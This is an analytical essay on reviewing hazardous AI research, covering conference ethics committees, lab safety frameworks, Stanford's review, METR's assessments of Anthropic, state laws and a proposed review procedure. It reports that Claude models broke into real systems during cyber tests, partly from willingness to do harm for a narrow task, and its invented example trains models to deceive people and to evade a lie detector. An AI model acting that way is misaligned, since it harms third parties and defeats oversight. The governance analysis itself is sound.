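Even an obvious misuse risk may not reach a specialist. The NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers to report clear problems, such as a paper that fails to discuss how others could misuse its method, to the area chair who oversees the paper's review, without requesting an ethics review. The area chair can either ask for a revision or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it to another conference. This makes sense if the paper only needs another paragraph, but less so if nobody on the committee knows how dangerous the method is.

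Computer security conferences come closest to reviewing for misuse, since their researchers regularly find weaknesses that criminals could exploit. Hantke and colleagues describe research ethics committees at three of the four leading security conferences. One or two committee members read each flagged paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, and the program chairs decide. The researchers Hantke's team interviewed distinguished harm from the research itself from harm caused by publishing it, such as revealing an unknown vulnerability.

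Security researchers also have a fairly settled practice of telling the affected company first and giving it time to fix the weakness. ACL's ethics chairs recommended the same approach in 2024, after attacks on language models became one of the main themes in the papers they reviewed. It works best when there is a company to tell and a weakness it can fix. A training method that makes every model more capable of causing harm may have no equivalent remedy.

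Conference review also comes late. By the time a reviewer flags a paper, the authors have usually finished the experiments, and NeurIPS allows them to post the paper online before the conference has reviewed it. A dangerous method may therefore already be public when the chairs reject the paper.

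## How AI laboratories and funders review research before it runs or is released

Unlike a conference, a laboratory or funder can stop a dangerous experiment before anyone runs it. But the large AI companies publish much more about how they decide to release a model than about how they choose experiments or approve papers. Stanford University's review of AI research projects is the most fully described, and researchers there must complete it before they receive certain grants.

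### What the companies have published

Anthropic's main safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026. The company also publishes reports on how dangerous its models are, and the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a section on the review that comes before staff start using a new model internally. An in-house team called Alignment Stress-Testing reviews the company's risk reports too, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). (METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.)

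All of this centres on models, so a paper describing a new training method would be reviewed only if Anthropic has a separate procedure for papers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also focus their reviews on models. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release and some powerful agents that only its own staff use. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review before launch once a model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability, and extends this to some large-scale internal uses. The company has separately described a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates research projects and collaborations against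 Google's AI principles, but a description of the council's role doesn't show what it approves or refuses.

Microsoft has the longest record of reviewing its own research. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a research ethics programme that Microsoft set up in 2013, which considers effects on communities and societies as well as on study participants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues modelled part of the Stanford review on this programme.

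Reviewing only releases would miss experiments that are dangerous while they run. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation let them reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A biosafety committee would recognise the security failure as a containment problem. Someone needed to check that the test environment was isolated before the experiment began, whether or not the company meant to release the model in that form.

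### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford started its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover AI research that ethics boards don't examine. It tied the review to funding because researchers who can skip an ethics board still need grants. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, which runs the grant competitions, agreed not to release funds until a project had completed the review.

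Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design applies them. The principles and explanation were added because, in early versions of the statement, researchers tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

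The institute first decides on merit which proposals it wants to fund. At least two faculty panellists then read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. Each panellist rates their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which researchers must respond. The chairs handle the correspondence, partly so that panellists can stay anonymous to their colleagues. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

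In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. But at least one panellist wanted to veto several projects, and members differed over how aggressively to raise problems or recommend rejection.

The most useful numbers for hazard review come from comparing what researchers noticed with what the panel added. Bernstein and colleagues counted the panellists' issues only when the researchers had not already raised them:

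| Issue | Small-grant proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where panellists added it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

By this count, the researchers or the panel saw a dual-use risk in 18 of the 35 projects, and in 8 of those only the panel saw it. This is a good argument against relying on researchers to report their own hazards, even in a statement about risk that their funding depends on. But some of the panel's additions may have been far-fetched, since nobody checked them against an independent standard.

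All the survey respondents were willing to go through the review process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. But in interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. Another six expected the review to shape work that was still at an early stage. One said the panel's concerns were about data collection that had already finished, so it was too late to change anything.

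These are self-reports from people who had just received grants, and some had applied because they liked the idea of the review. The survey got no response from a third of the projects. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the researchers would have done without the review.

Some researchers also complained that they couldn't tell from the comments how serious each problem was. The panel rated its overall level of concern numerically but kept the rating private.

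By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024). The statement now comes with more guidance, including questions about what could go wrong and examples of common risks. Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of the institute's projects.

One of these projects, a proposed algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, is close to what an AI hazard reviewer would see. The examples in the template helped the researchers realise that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. They proposed to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. In response, the panel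 developed a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. The template had helped the researchers identify the risk, but neither they nor the panel had a ready way to address it.

Nobody has published a measure of how consistently the panel judges projects. Bernstein and colleagues wrote that the pilot suggested different panellists would show similar levels of concern, but they gave no figure and called for a proper study. The average kappa of 0.96 they report measures how well two analysts agreed when sorting comments into themes, not whether panellists agreed about the risks. Stanford HAI's 2024 account gives the numbers of projects and risks but doesn't report how often panellists agreed.

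Two panellists at Stanford score every proposal before the panel meets, so the data for a first estimate of their agreement should already exist. The result would need careful interpretation, because Stanford deliberately pairs people with different expertise, and some disagreement between them is a sign that the pairing works.

### Risk sheets and publication policies

The Stanford form is meant for all AI research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) offer a narrower tool, a "risk sheet" for AI safety papers. Researchers fill it in to explain how their work would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that permanently damages humanity's prospects, how it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and how it might instead speed up dangerous progress.

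Hendrycks and Mazeika tell researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and capabilities. More capable models often score higher on safety tests because they are better at most things, so a higher score does not prove that a method made a model safer than it would otherwise have become. For example, they plot each image classifier's ability to detect unusual inputs against its ordinary accuracy. The two rise together, and a method counts as a safety improvement if it lifts a model above the trend.

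Suppose a team trains a model to catch its own mistakes during long tasks, and that among existing models, each extra percentage point of tasks completed comes with one extra point of mistakes caught. The training raises task completion by 15 points and the share of mistakes caught by 20. About 15 of those 20 points would have come with any equal gain in capability, so the team can call the other 5 a safety improvement. If the share of mistakes caught had risen by only 15 points, the work would be capabilities research labeled as safety research.

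Reviewers could check this calculation, so it is better than a box marked "improves safety". But they could still disagree about which tests to use, or about whether 5 points of safety are worth 15 points of capability. The calculation also captures little of the risk of misuse. A program that finds ways around chatbots' safeguards would pass easily, because it doesn't change how capable the chatbots are.

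The sheet also depends on a contested view of what safety research is. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that training models on people's preferences can largely amount to making them more capable, since users prefer smarter models. Many researchers consider the same training a central safety technique. Hendrycks and Mazeika also reject the argument that safety researchers must sometimes advance capabilities to study future dangers. They reply that many neglected safety problems need no such advance, and that the rest of the field will develop the capabilities anyway. A reviewer who accepts their reply will judge a completed sheet more strictly than one who doesn't.

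Some safety groups have gone further and made secrecy the default. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. In 2022 the London company Conjecture published a policy that sorts projects into secret, private and public. When nobody is sure whether to publish a result, these policies keep it internal until someone argues for release, whereas an ordinary publication process would release it unless someone objected.

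Neither the risk sheet nor these two policies came with a test of whether different people would apply them the same way. Conjecture's three categories would be easy to test, since two staff members could separately classify the same twenty results. The risk sheet would be harder to test because most of its answers are paragraphs.

### Anthropic and METR on the same models

In 2026 two organisations published judgments about the same AI models. Anthropic's August report included a section on the risk that AI would automate AI research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared in November.

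Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but differed over whether those models had crossed an early warning threshold in the company's policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

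The numbers differed much less than the verdicts did. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version of its report. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but conceded that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

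METR's estimate was therefore also below the threshold, and the disagreement was mostly about how to report an uncertain estimate so close to it. If the best estimate is 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 46%. Two assessors who both believe this could fairly write "not yet" and "plausibly yes". Asking both assessors for a probability would have shown how little they disagreed, whereas a yes-or-no question would have made their views look contradictory.

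The wording of the threshold left more room for disagreement. A company can meet it based on what it observes or what it expects, so two assessors who agree about the present could still disagree about what to expect. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

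In an earlier exchange, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk of its models automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. Much of that evidence was a survey of 16 staff, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

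The August case is too little evidence to estimate how often assessors of AI hazards disagree. One disagreement in one case is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%. The judgment was also unusually close, which made disagreement more likely. On the other hand, METR read Anthropic's reasoning before reaching its own conclusion, so this was not a duplicate review, and the reading probably brought their conclusions closer together. Moreover, both organizations were judging the state of a company's models, which is a different task from deciding whether a proposed experiment should go ahead.

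Alongside the review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, so the staff may not have been unanimous. METR notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

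### Why laboratories are hard to compare

AI laboratories rarely review the same project, so their decisions are hard to compare. If one company refuses 10% of its proposed experiments and another refuses 2%, the first may be stricter, or its researchers may propose more dangerous work. Multi-hospital trials exposed conflicts between ethics boards, but competing AI companies have few joint projects of that kind.

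The nearest thing to a shared reviewer is METR, which examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Using one assessor for all four companies removes one source of variation. But the report covered the risk from agents already in use, and it doesn't show whether the companies' own reviewers would judge the same experiment alike.

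The files are also secret. Even in METR's October assessment, where it had extensive access, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a sound reason, and it resembles a biosafety committee's reason for withholding the details of a dangerous method. But it means outsiders can read METR's conclusion and can't check whether they would have reached it.

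The terms of access also affect what gets published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. If companies did use such vetoes, the harshest reviews would be the most likely to go unpublished, and the published ones would make companies and outside assessors seem to agree more than they do. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least learn of any gaps.

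Reviewers inside a company are often its employees, so they have the same reasons to be lenient as members of an animal committee judging a colleague's protocol, and they may share their employer's biases. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting the people who report them. This helps if someone breaks a rule, but it does less for a reviewer who thinks a permitted experiment is too dangerous.

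### What state laws require

Three US states have passed laws on how large AI developers manage severe risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

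These laws mostly concern models and incidents, not research proposals or papers. California's goes somewhat further by requiring a large developer's framework to also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. A company that lets a powerful new model run experiments would therefore have to consider the danger before any release. But the law does not require the company to review each experiment or assess whether a paper would help an attacker.

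The Illinois audits could eventually produce the first outside evidence on how laboratories apply their own rules. Whether the audits cover research review will probably depend on each company's framework, because an auditor can check that a company followed a procedure for reviewing experiments only if the company has written one down.

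## A review design for laboratories and conferences

No published procedure for reviewing AI research comes with evidence that different reviewers would apply it in the same way, so a laboratory or conference has to assemble its own. The table sets out an eight-step procedure. "Untested" means nobody has measured whether the step makes reviewers more consistent or their decisions safer, even if some institutions already use it.

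| Step | What happens | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limit | The institution decides how much risk it will accept before it sees any paper | Untested |
| 2. Triggers | Authors declare whether their work matches a list, and staff check | Untested |
| 3. Form | Each reviewer answers the same six questions in writing | Tested elsewhere (surgery); one small trial on a review committee was inconclusive |
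| 4. Private scores | Reviewers estimate the risk alone before they talk | Tested elsewhere (experiments on group decisions) |
| 5. Objection rule | One serious objection sends the paper to a second panel | Untested |
| 6. Precedents | The panel writes down its reasons and later panels consult them | Untested |
| 7. Appeal | Authors can ask a fresh panel to reconsider | Untested |
| 8. Noise audit | Several reviewers judge the same cases | Tested on review committees, as a way to measure disagreement |

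Only the step that measures disagreement has a good record on review committees. The steps meant to reduce disagreement are mostly reasonable guesses.

An invented paper shows how they would work. A team wants to train small language models to deceive people, because testing a program that detects lying requires a model known to lie. The team plans to publish the training conversations, the models, the detector, and an appendix that ranks the kinds of lie the detector misses.

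### Fixing the limit first

The institution should settle how much danger is acceptable before anyone has a favourite project at stake. Suppose the team's laboratory defines serious harm as a death, or losses of at least $10 million, that would probably not have happened without the work. It accepts up to a 2% chance of serious harm from ordinary research, and up to 5% from work that defenders need and can't get more safely. (These figures are only for illustration. A laboratory would want a far lower limit for anything that could kill thousands.)

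Greene and colleagues suggest borrowing an approach from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a level of risk so low that almost everyone would presumably accept it, then requires the precautions needed to get below it. They concede that misuse of research is much harder to model than a reactor accident, but think a common threshold would at least help reviewers clarify their disagreements.

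When reviewers give numbers for both the risk and the limit they would accept, a chair can see whether two reviewers disagree about the odds or about the limit. Reviewers often can't tell a 2% risk from a 5% one, but those who only write "acceptable" are making the same judgment without showing it.

A more serious problem is that every panel will make the same mistake if the limit is too lenient. Neither the reviewers nor the company's managers should set it alone, because outsiders bear much of the risk. Publishing the limit and setting a date to revise it would give them a chance to object.

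### Triggers and declarations

The ICML 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), marks the ethics flag as optional. Since two NeurIPS committees flagged almost entirely different papers, a list of triggers seems a better main route than reviewers' discretion. Work would go to hazard review if it:

- trains a model to have a harmful trait, such as deceiving people or evading monitoring;
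- tests whether a model can deceive, copy itself, or help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks;
- describes a way around the safeguards of a system in use;
- switches off a model's safeguards, or gives it access to the internet, laboratory equipment or its own training;
- improves a model's general abilities by more than a stated margin, even if the aim is safety.

The deception paper matches the first two items on the list. Reviewers could also refer a paper that matches none of the items, provided they name a harm and explain how it might happen. Otherwise the list would miss unexpected cases, as the old US lists missed the cockroach-killing fungus.

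*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) proposes similar triggers for research that AI systems carry out themselves. A person would have to give explicit, logged authorisation for any physical experiment an AI initiates, any irreversible intervention, and any release of an agent that can modify itself.

Authors would declare which triggers apply and supply the facts, but someone else would judge the risk. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* (2025) argues for this division of labour because scientists' biases and limited knowledge lead them to misjudge the risks and benefits of their own work.

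Authors should also state in the declaration what they have done about the danger. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, found that 57% acknowledged that others could misuse the work but only 15% reported a countermeasure. The gap may be smaller in practice, since some authors probably withheld their code for safety without saying so. On the most generous count, 70% of the papers had taken some precaution.

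Authors can get around a declaration by answering "no". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards that apply to any paper reporting a test of certain dangerous abilities, including strategic deception, whatever the test found. Authors therefore can't avoid the standards by playing down their results. Software can search every submission for such tests, as Bengio and colleagues recommended for common ethics problems, and check the declaration against the text.

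Random checks would catch some of the rest. Suppose 1,000 papers declare "no" and ten of them are wrong. If staff read 5% of the papers, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they read 25%, the maximum the new US policy on dangerous biology allows for its audits, the chance is 94%. Any one dishonest author would still have a 95% chance of escaping a check at the lower rate and a 75% chance at the higher one, so the penalty would have to be large enough to deter them despite those odds.

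A compulsory declaration also invites box-ticking. USENIX Security now requires every submission to include a page analysing who the research could affect, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about copying text for ethics sections from other papers or having a language model write it. Short answers are hard to assess too. In the conference checklist attached to *ARA* (2026), a paper on assessing reproducibility, the answer on safeguards against misuse is "N/A", followed by one sentence saying that the method and dataset carry no such risk. That may well be right, but the sentence gives a reviewer little to check.

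A list of triggers helps because most authors would only have to confirm a few facts. Only those whose work matches the list would need to write anything substantial, which a reviewer would read.

### Six questions on the form

Greene and colleagues found that a form based on likelihood and size of harm still hid what reviewers were afraid of. They recommend that reviewers also state what could be harmed and how. Here is how one reviewer might complete such a form for the deception paper:

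| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What specific harm could follow? | Fraudsters run a chatbot whose lies pass the detector |
| By what mechanism? | They train a larger model on the kinds of lie that the appendix ranks as hardest to catch |
| How likely is it? | 20% within three years, if the team publishes everything |
| What is already public? | Ways to train deceptive models, but no list of this detector's failures |
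| What is the benefit? | Developers learn where the detector fails before they rely on it |
| Which safeguards would help? | Publish the overall error rate, and share the ranked list only with vetted researchers |

In answering the question about mechanism, this reviewer is more worried about the appendix than the models, although the models sound more dangerous. When work is presented as safety research, reviewers should answer the same question by stating what the training newly enables a model to do.

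Hantke and colleagues' interviewees rated numerical ethics scores 2.55 for usefulness on average, compared with 4.35 for written feedback to authors. The form therefore needs the written answers, along with one number, the likelihood, to compare with the limit.

Greene and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers background facts that past reviews have shown to matter, such as how often similar projects succeed and how many people have the skills to misuse them. This should reduce disagreement caused by missing information, but any errors in the facts will mislead all the reviewers in the same way.

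A well-completed form can itself be dangerous, as a biosafety committee's minutes can. At ICLR, where reviews are public, the mechanism would have to go in a private field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a public log that records only that a restriction exists, which categories of material it covers, how restricted they are, who signed the decision and when it is due for review. The details would stay in a restricted file.

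### Scoring alone

Each reviewer completes the form before seeing anyone else's. Greene and colleagues recommend private reflection, followed by a round in which each member shares their initial thoughts in full. This makes it harder for the group to fix on the first idea someone mentions, or for confident and senior members to dominate. The evidence comes from research on group decisions in general, and they call for studies of how the practice affects biosafety committees.

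Suppose the five reviewers of the deception paper put the chance of serious harm at 1%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 20%. All agree that defenders need the work, so the limit is 5%. The median estimate, 3%, is under the limit, but the average, 5.8%, is over it. An institution that hadn't decided in advance which figure to use could pick whichever one gave the answer it wanted.

The reviewer who wrote 20% might be confused, or might be the only one who noticed the problem with the appendix.

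### Larger panels or an objection rule

If a quarter of experts would object to a paper, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 24% chance of containing no objector. With eight reviewers, the chance falls to 10%:

0.75^8 = 0.100

If only an eighth of experts would object, it takes 18 reviewers to bring the chance below 10%:

0.875^17 = 0.103

0.875^18 = 0.090

But if the panel then decides by majority vote, adding reviewers makes a minority objection less likely to prevail. Suppose a quarter of experts would object and discussion changes no minds. A majority of a five-person panel would object 10% of the time. A majority of an 18-person panel would object only about 0.5% of the time, even though at least one member would almost always object.

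An objection rule deals with this. If any reviewer privately estimates a risk above the limit and can name the harm and the mechanism, the paper goes to five new reviewers. They read the objection without its author's name and without the original panel's scores, make their own private estimates, and decide by the median. (If most of the original panel is already over the limit, there is no need for a second one.)

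The cost is false alarms. Suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of raising a serious but mistaken objection to a harmless paper, and every second panel has five members:

| Size of original panel | Chance someone objects, if a quarter of experts would | Chance someone objects, if an eighth would | Harmless papers sent to a second panel | Average reviews per harmless paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
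| 5 | 76% | 49% | 23% | 6.1 |
| 8 | 90% | 66% | 34% | 9.7 |
| 18 | 99% | 91% | 60% | 21.0 |

A panel of five with the objection rule needs far fewer reviews than a panel of 18, but it still misses about half of the dangers that only one expert in eight would see. Choosing members with different expertise would probably help more than adding members at random. A panel that always includes someone who has studied fraud doesn't depend on luck to notice a fraud risk. Five colleagues from one team may share blind spots, in which case all the percentages in the table are too optimistic.

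The rule works much better if written objections persuade people who didn't think of them. It raises the chance of stopping a paper that a quarter of experts oppose from 10% to 17% if objections never persuade such people, and to 76% if they always do. But persuasive objections can also be mistaken, and the rule could then stop up to 23% of harmless papers.

Nobody has measured this for hazard reviews. A laboratory could do so by giving each of a few dozen papers to two new panels, showing the objection to only one of them, and comparing their estimates.

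In the invented case, the new reviewers read about the appendix and estimate the risk of publishing everything at 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 15%, so their median of 8% is over the limit. Their median falls to 2% if only vetted researchers can access the ranked list, and they approve the paper on that condition. The original panel's median would have allowed publication of the whole appendix.

### Precedents and appeals

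The panel should give its reasons in the written decision: the ranked list was new, it was specific enough to train against, and defenders could get it another way. A later panel reviewing a list of messages that evade a spam filter can then check whether the same reasons apply. A record showing only that the laboratory once restricted a list of a detector's failures would be much less useful to that panel.

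Hantke and colleagues recommend that conferences share anonymised decisions to reject papers on ethical grounds, so that authors can see what is considered unacceptable. One of their interviewees had seen a leading security conference accept a paper that another had rejected for ethical reasons. A shared archive would at least reveal such conflicts. Each precedent should also have an expiry date, because a list of failures stops being dangerous once developers have fixed them.

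An appeal lets authors raise facts the panel may have missed, for example that the ranked list is already online. Navaie would send a contested restriction to a committee in which at least half the members took no part in the original decision. One appeal is probably enough, because authors who could appeal indefinitely would eventually find a lenient panel.

Reviewers and safety staff should be able to appeal against approvals, because authors have no reason to challenge an approval that was too generous. If appeals are the only way to correct precedents and authors alone bring them, only refusals will be challenged, and the precedents will become more lenient over time.

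Navaie wants committee members to sign their decisions publicly because named reviewers have a reason to be careful. But a laboratory's reviewers are judging colleagues, so they probably need anonymity, as at Stanford, with their names kept in a file that an outside auditor can read.

### Designing the noise audit

Reviewing a random sample of papers twice is a poor way to study ethics flags because they are rare. At NeurIPS, only 42 of the 882 duplicated papers received a flag from either committee, so most of the extra work went into papers that neither committee flagged.

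Suppose reviewers flag 30 out of 1,000 papers and the organisers can have 100 reviewed again. A random 100 would include about three flagged papers. Choosing all 30 flagged papers and 70 of the other 970 is much better. The new reviewers shouldn't know which papers were flagged.

Suppose they flag 12 of the 30 and one of the 70. The overlap is easy to read: when one committee flags a paper, another does so 40% of the time. Estimating kappa is harder, because each of the 70 papers stands for about 14 that nobody checked:

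| Flags among the 70 | Estimated flags among all 970 | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.32 |

A single flag changes kappa substantially. The figures may also be a little high, because reviewers who see many worrying papers in a batch may start to expect them.

The audit also needs test cases with agreed answers, written by people outside the institution, to catch errors that everyone shares. Some can be old hazards with known outcomes, such as a security weakness that criminals exploited before the company fixed it, and others can be ordinary proposals with a danger planted in them. The set should also include harmless papers that sound alarming, to measure false alarms. Greene and colleagues also recommend adding clearly safe and clearly dangerous projects as benchmarks.

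Twenty test cases are too few to grade individual reviewers. A reviewer who catches eight of ten planted hazards might have a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. But pooling the results across all reviewers would show which types of hazard the institution tends to miss. The people who write the cases can share the reviewers' blind spots, so a good result offers only limited reassurance.

Cena-Diez's online tool for biosafety levels lets several people assess the same scenario independently and calculates their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, as they finish. English ethics committees do a similar exercise in which they judge the same real proposals. A tool like Cena-Diez's could let competing AI companies judge the same invented proposals without revealing anything about their own research.

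### What a laboratory can do and a conference can't

| | Laboratory | Conference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time of review | Before the experiment and again before release | After the experiment, sometimes after the paper is online |
| Strongest action | Stop the work | Refuse to publish it |
| Time available | As long as the project can wait | Set by the conference timetable |
| Confidentiality | Everything can stay inside | Outside reviewers must see the paper |
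| Main weakness | Reviewers work for the company that wants the results | Authors can submit elsewhere |

Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues for measures early in the research process because AI is hard to govern later. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends assessing AI-enabled biology before it begins and throughout the project. The deception paper shows why one early review isn't enough. Before the experiment, a laboratory can require the smallest adequate models and computers with no internet connection. But nobody yet knows whether the detector will miss one lie in a hundred or half of them, and the ranked list is far more dangerous if the detector misses half.

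Researchers will reasonably complain about delays. A laboratory can limit delays by giving panels a deadline and letting work that matches no trigger start at once. If a panel misses its deadline, the experiment should wait, because automatic approval would reward reviewers for being slow. The wait also gives managers a reason to allow reviewers enough time.

A conference can't wait as a laboratory can, and it has many more papers to review. At its 2023 flag rate, NeurIPS would have flagged about 690 papers in 2025. If triggers picked out that many, panels of five would have to write 3,450 reviews. In 2021, the conference had 105 ethics reviewers, who each handled four or five papers. At that rate, the panels would need about 770 specialists. Even with only two reviewers per paper, the 2021 reviewers struggled because they often had to read the whole paper to judge whether the authors had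 dealt with a problem.

Chairs would have to screen the papers before any panel met. If they forwarded the same share as at ACL in 2024, about 150 specialists could review the roughly 130 papers that remained. The conference should also give panels a random sample of the papers the chairs did not forward, to find out what the screening misses.

Suppose a university team with no laboratory review submits the deception paper after posting everything online. The panel can still make acceptance conditional on taking the ranked list down, but copies may survive. Two of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees largely dismissed the worry that rejected authors would publish elsewhere, since such papers earn little academic credit. The lack of credit may deter researchers, but a fraudster can use a method wherever it is published.

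Other conference rules can conflict with hazard review. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share their data and code publicly and permanently or face rejection. A hazard panel that wanted the ranked list kept private would need the power to grant an exception.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Nishi and colleagues would require authors to submit their plans for ethics review before they can submit a full paper to a conference. This would give conferences some of a laboratory's advantages, because reviewers could question the data collection and experiments while authors could still change them. A voluntary version is unlikely to work. Hantke and colleagues report that a service offering early ethics advice closed partly for lack of interest, and that authors with the most serious problems may not realise they need advice. Compulsory early review would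 be difficult for authors who don't yet know where they will submit, unless conferences accepted each other's reviews.

Hantke and colleagues propose a steering body to set shared ethics policies for the four leading security conferences, while each conference keeps its own committee. They also suggest including outside experts on those committees and randomly checking papers that were not flagged. Their interviewees liked the idea of a single committee for all four conferences but doubted it was practical.

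The proposals from Navaie and from Vishwarupe and colleagues look most like hazard review, but both start from the worry that AI safety researchers withhold too much. Navaie's committee decides whether researchers may withhold material. It must describe who could misuse the material, how much harm is plausible, what precautions are feasible, how restricted the material should be and when to reconsider. Any missing item counts against the restriction, so an incomplete form favours publication, which is the wrong default when the material may be dangerous. The committee can have as few as three members, including the lead researcher. Navaie reports a kappa of 0.79, but it comes from scoring eight published papers against a broader code of research practice, so it doesn't measure whether two committees would restrict the same material.

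Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to check the evidence behind claims that advanced models are safe. Authors would release their evidence, show it to a confidential panel, or weaken the claim. The panel would have five to seven members from universities and national AI safety institutes, and members would step aside if they had worked with a paper's authors in the previous five years. Evidence involving deception would always go to the full panel, so the invented paper would go there if its authors claimed that the detector made a model safe to release. The panel would judge only whether the evidence supported the claim, so it could approve a sound paper with a dangerous appendix. But it would already be reading the sensitive material, so it could also judge the hazard. The proposed pilot would cover at most five papers per conference.

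| Proposal | What reviewers would judge | Who would decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nishi and colleagues | Research plans, and concerns from earlier submissions | Conference ethics reviewers |
| Hantke and colleagues | Flagged security papers and a random sample of others | Each conference's committee, under shared policies |
| Navaie | Requests to withhold parts of AI safety research | At least three people, including the lead researcher |
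| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Evidence that an advanced model is safe | A confidential panel of five to seven |

None of the four proposals defines how much risk is too much, so two panels following the same one could agree on every fact about the deception paper and still reach opposite decisions.
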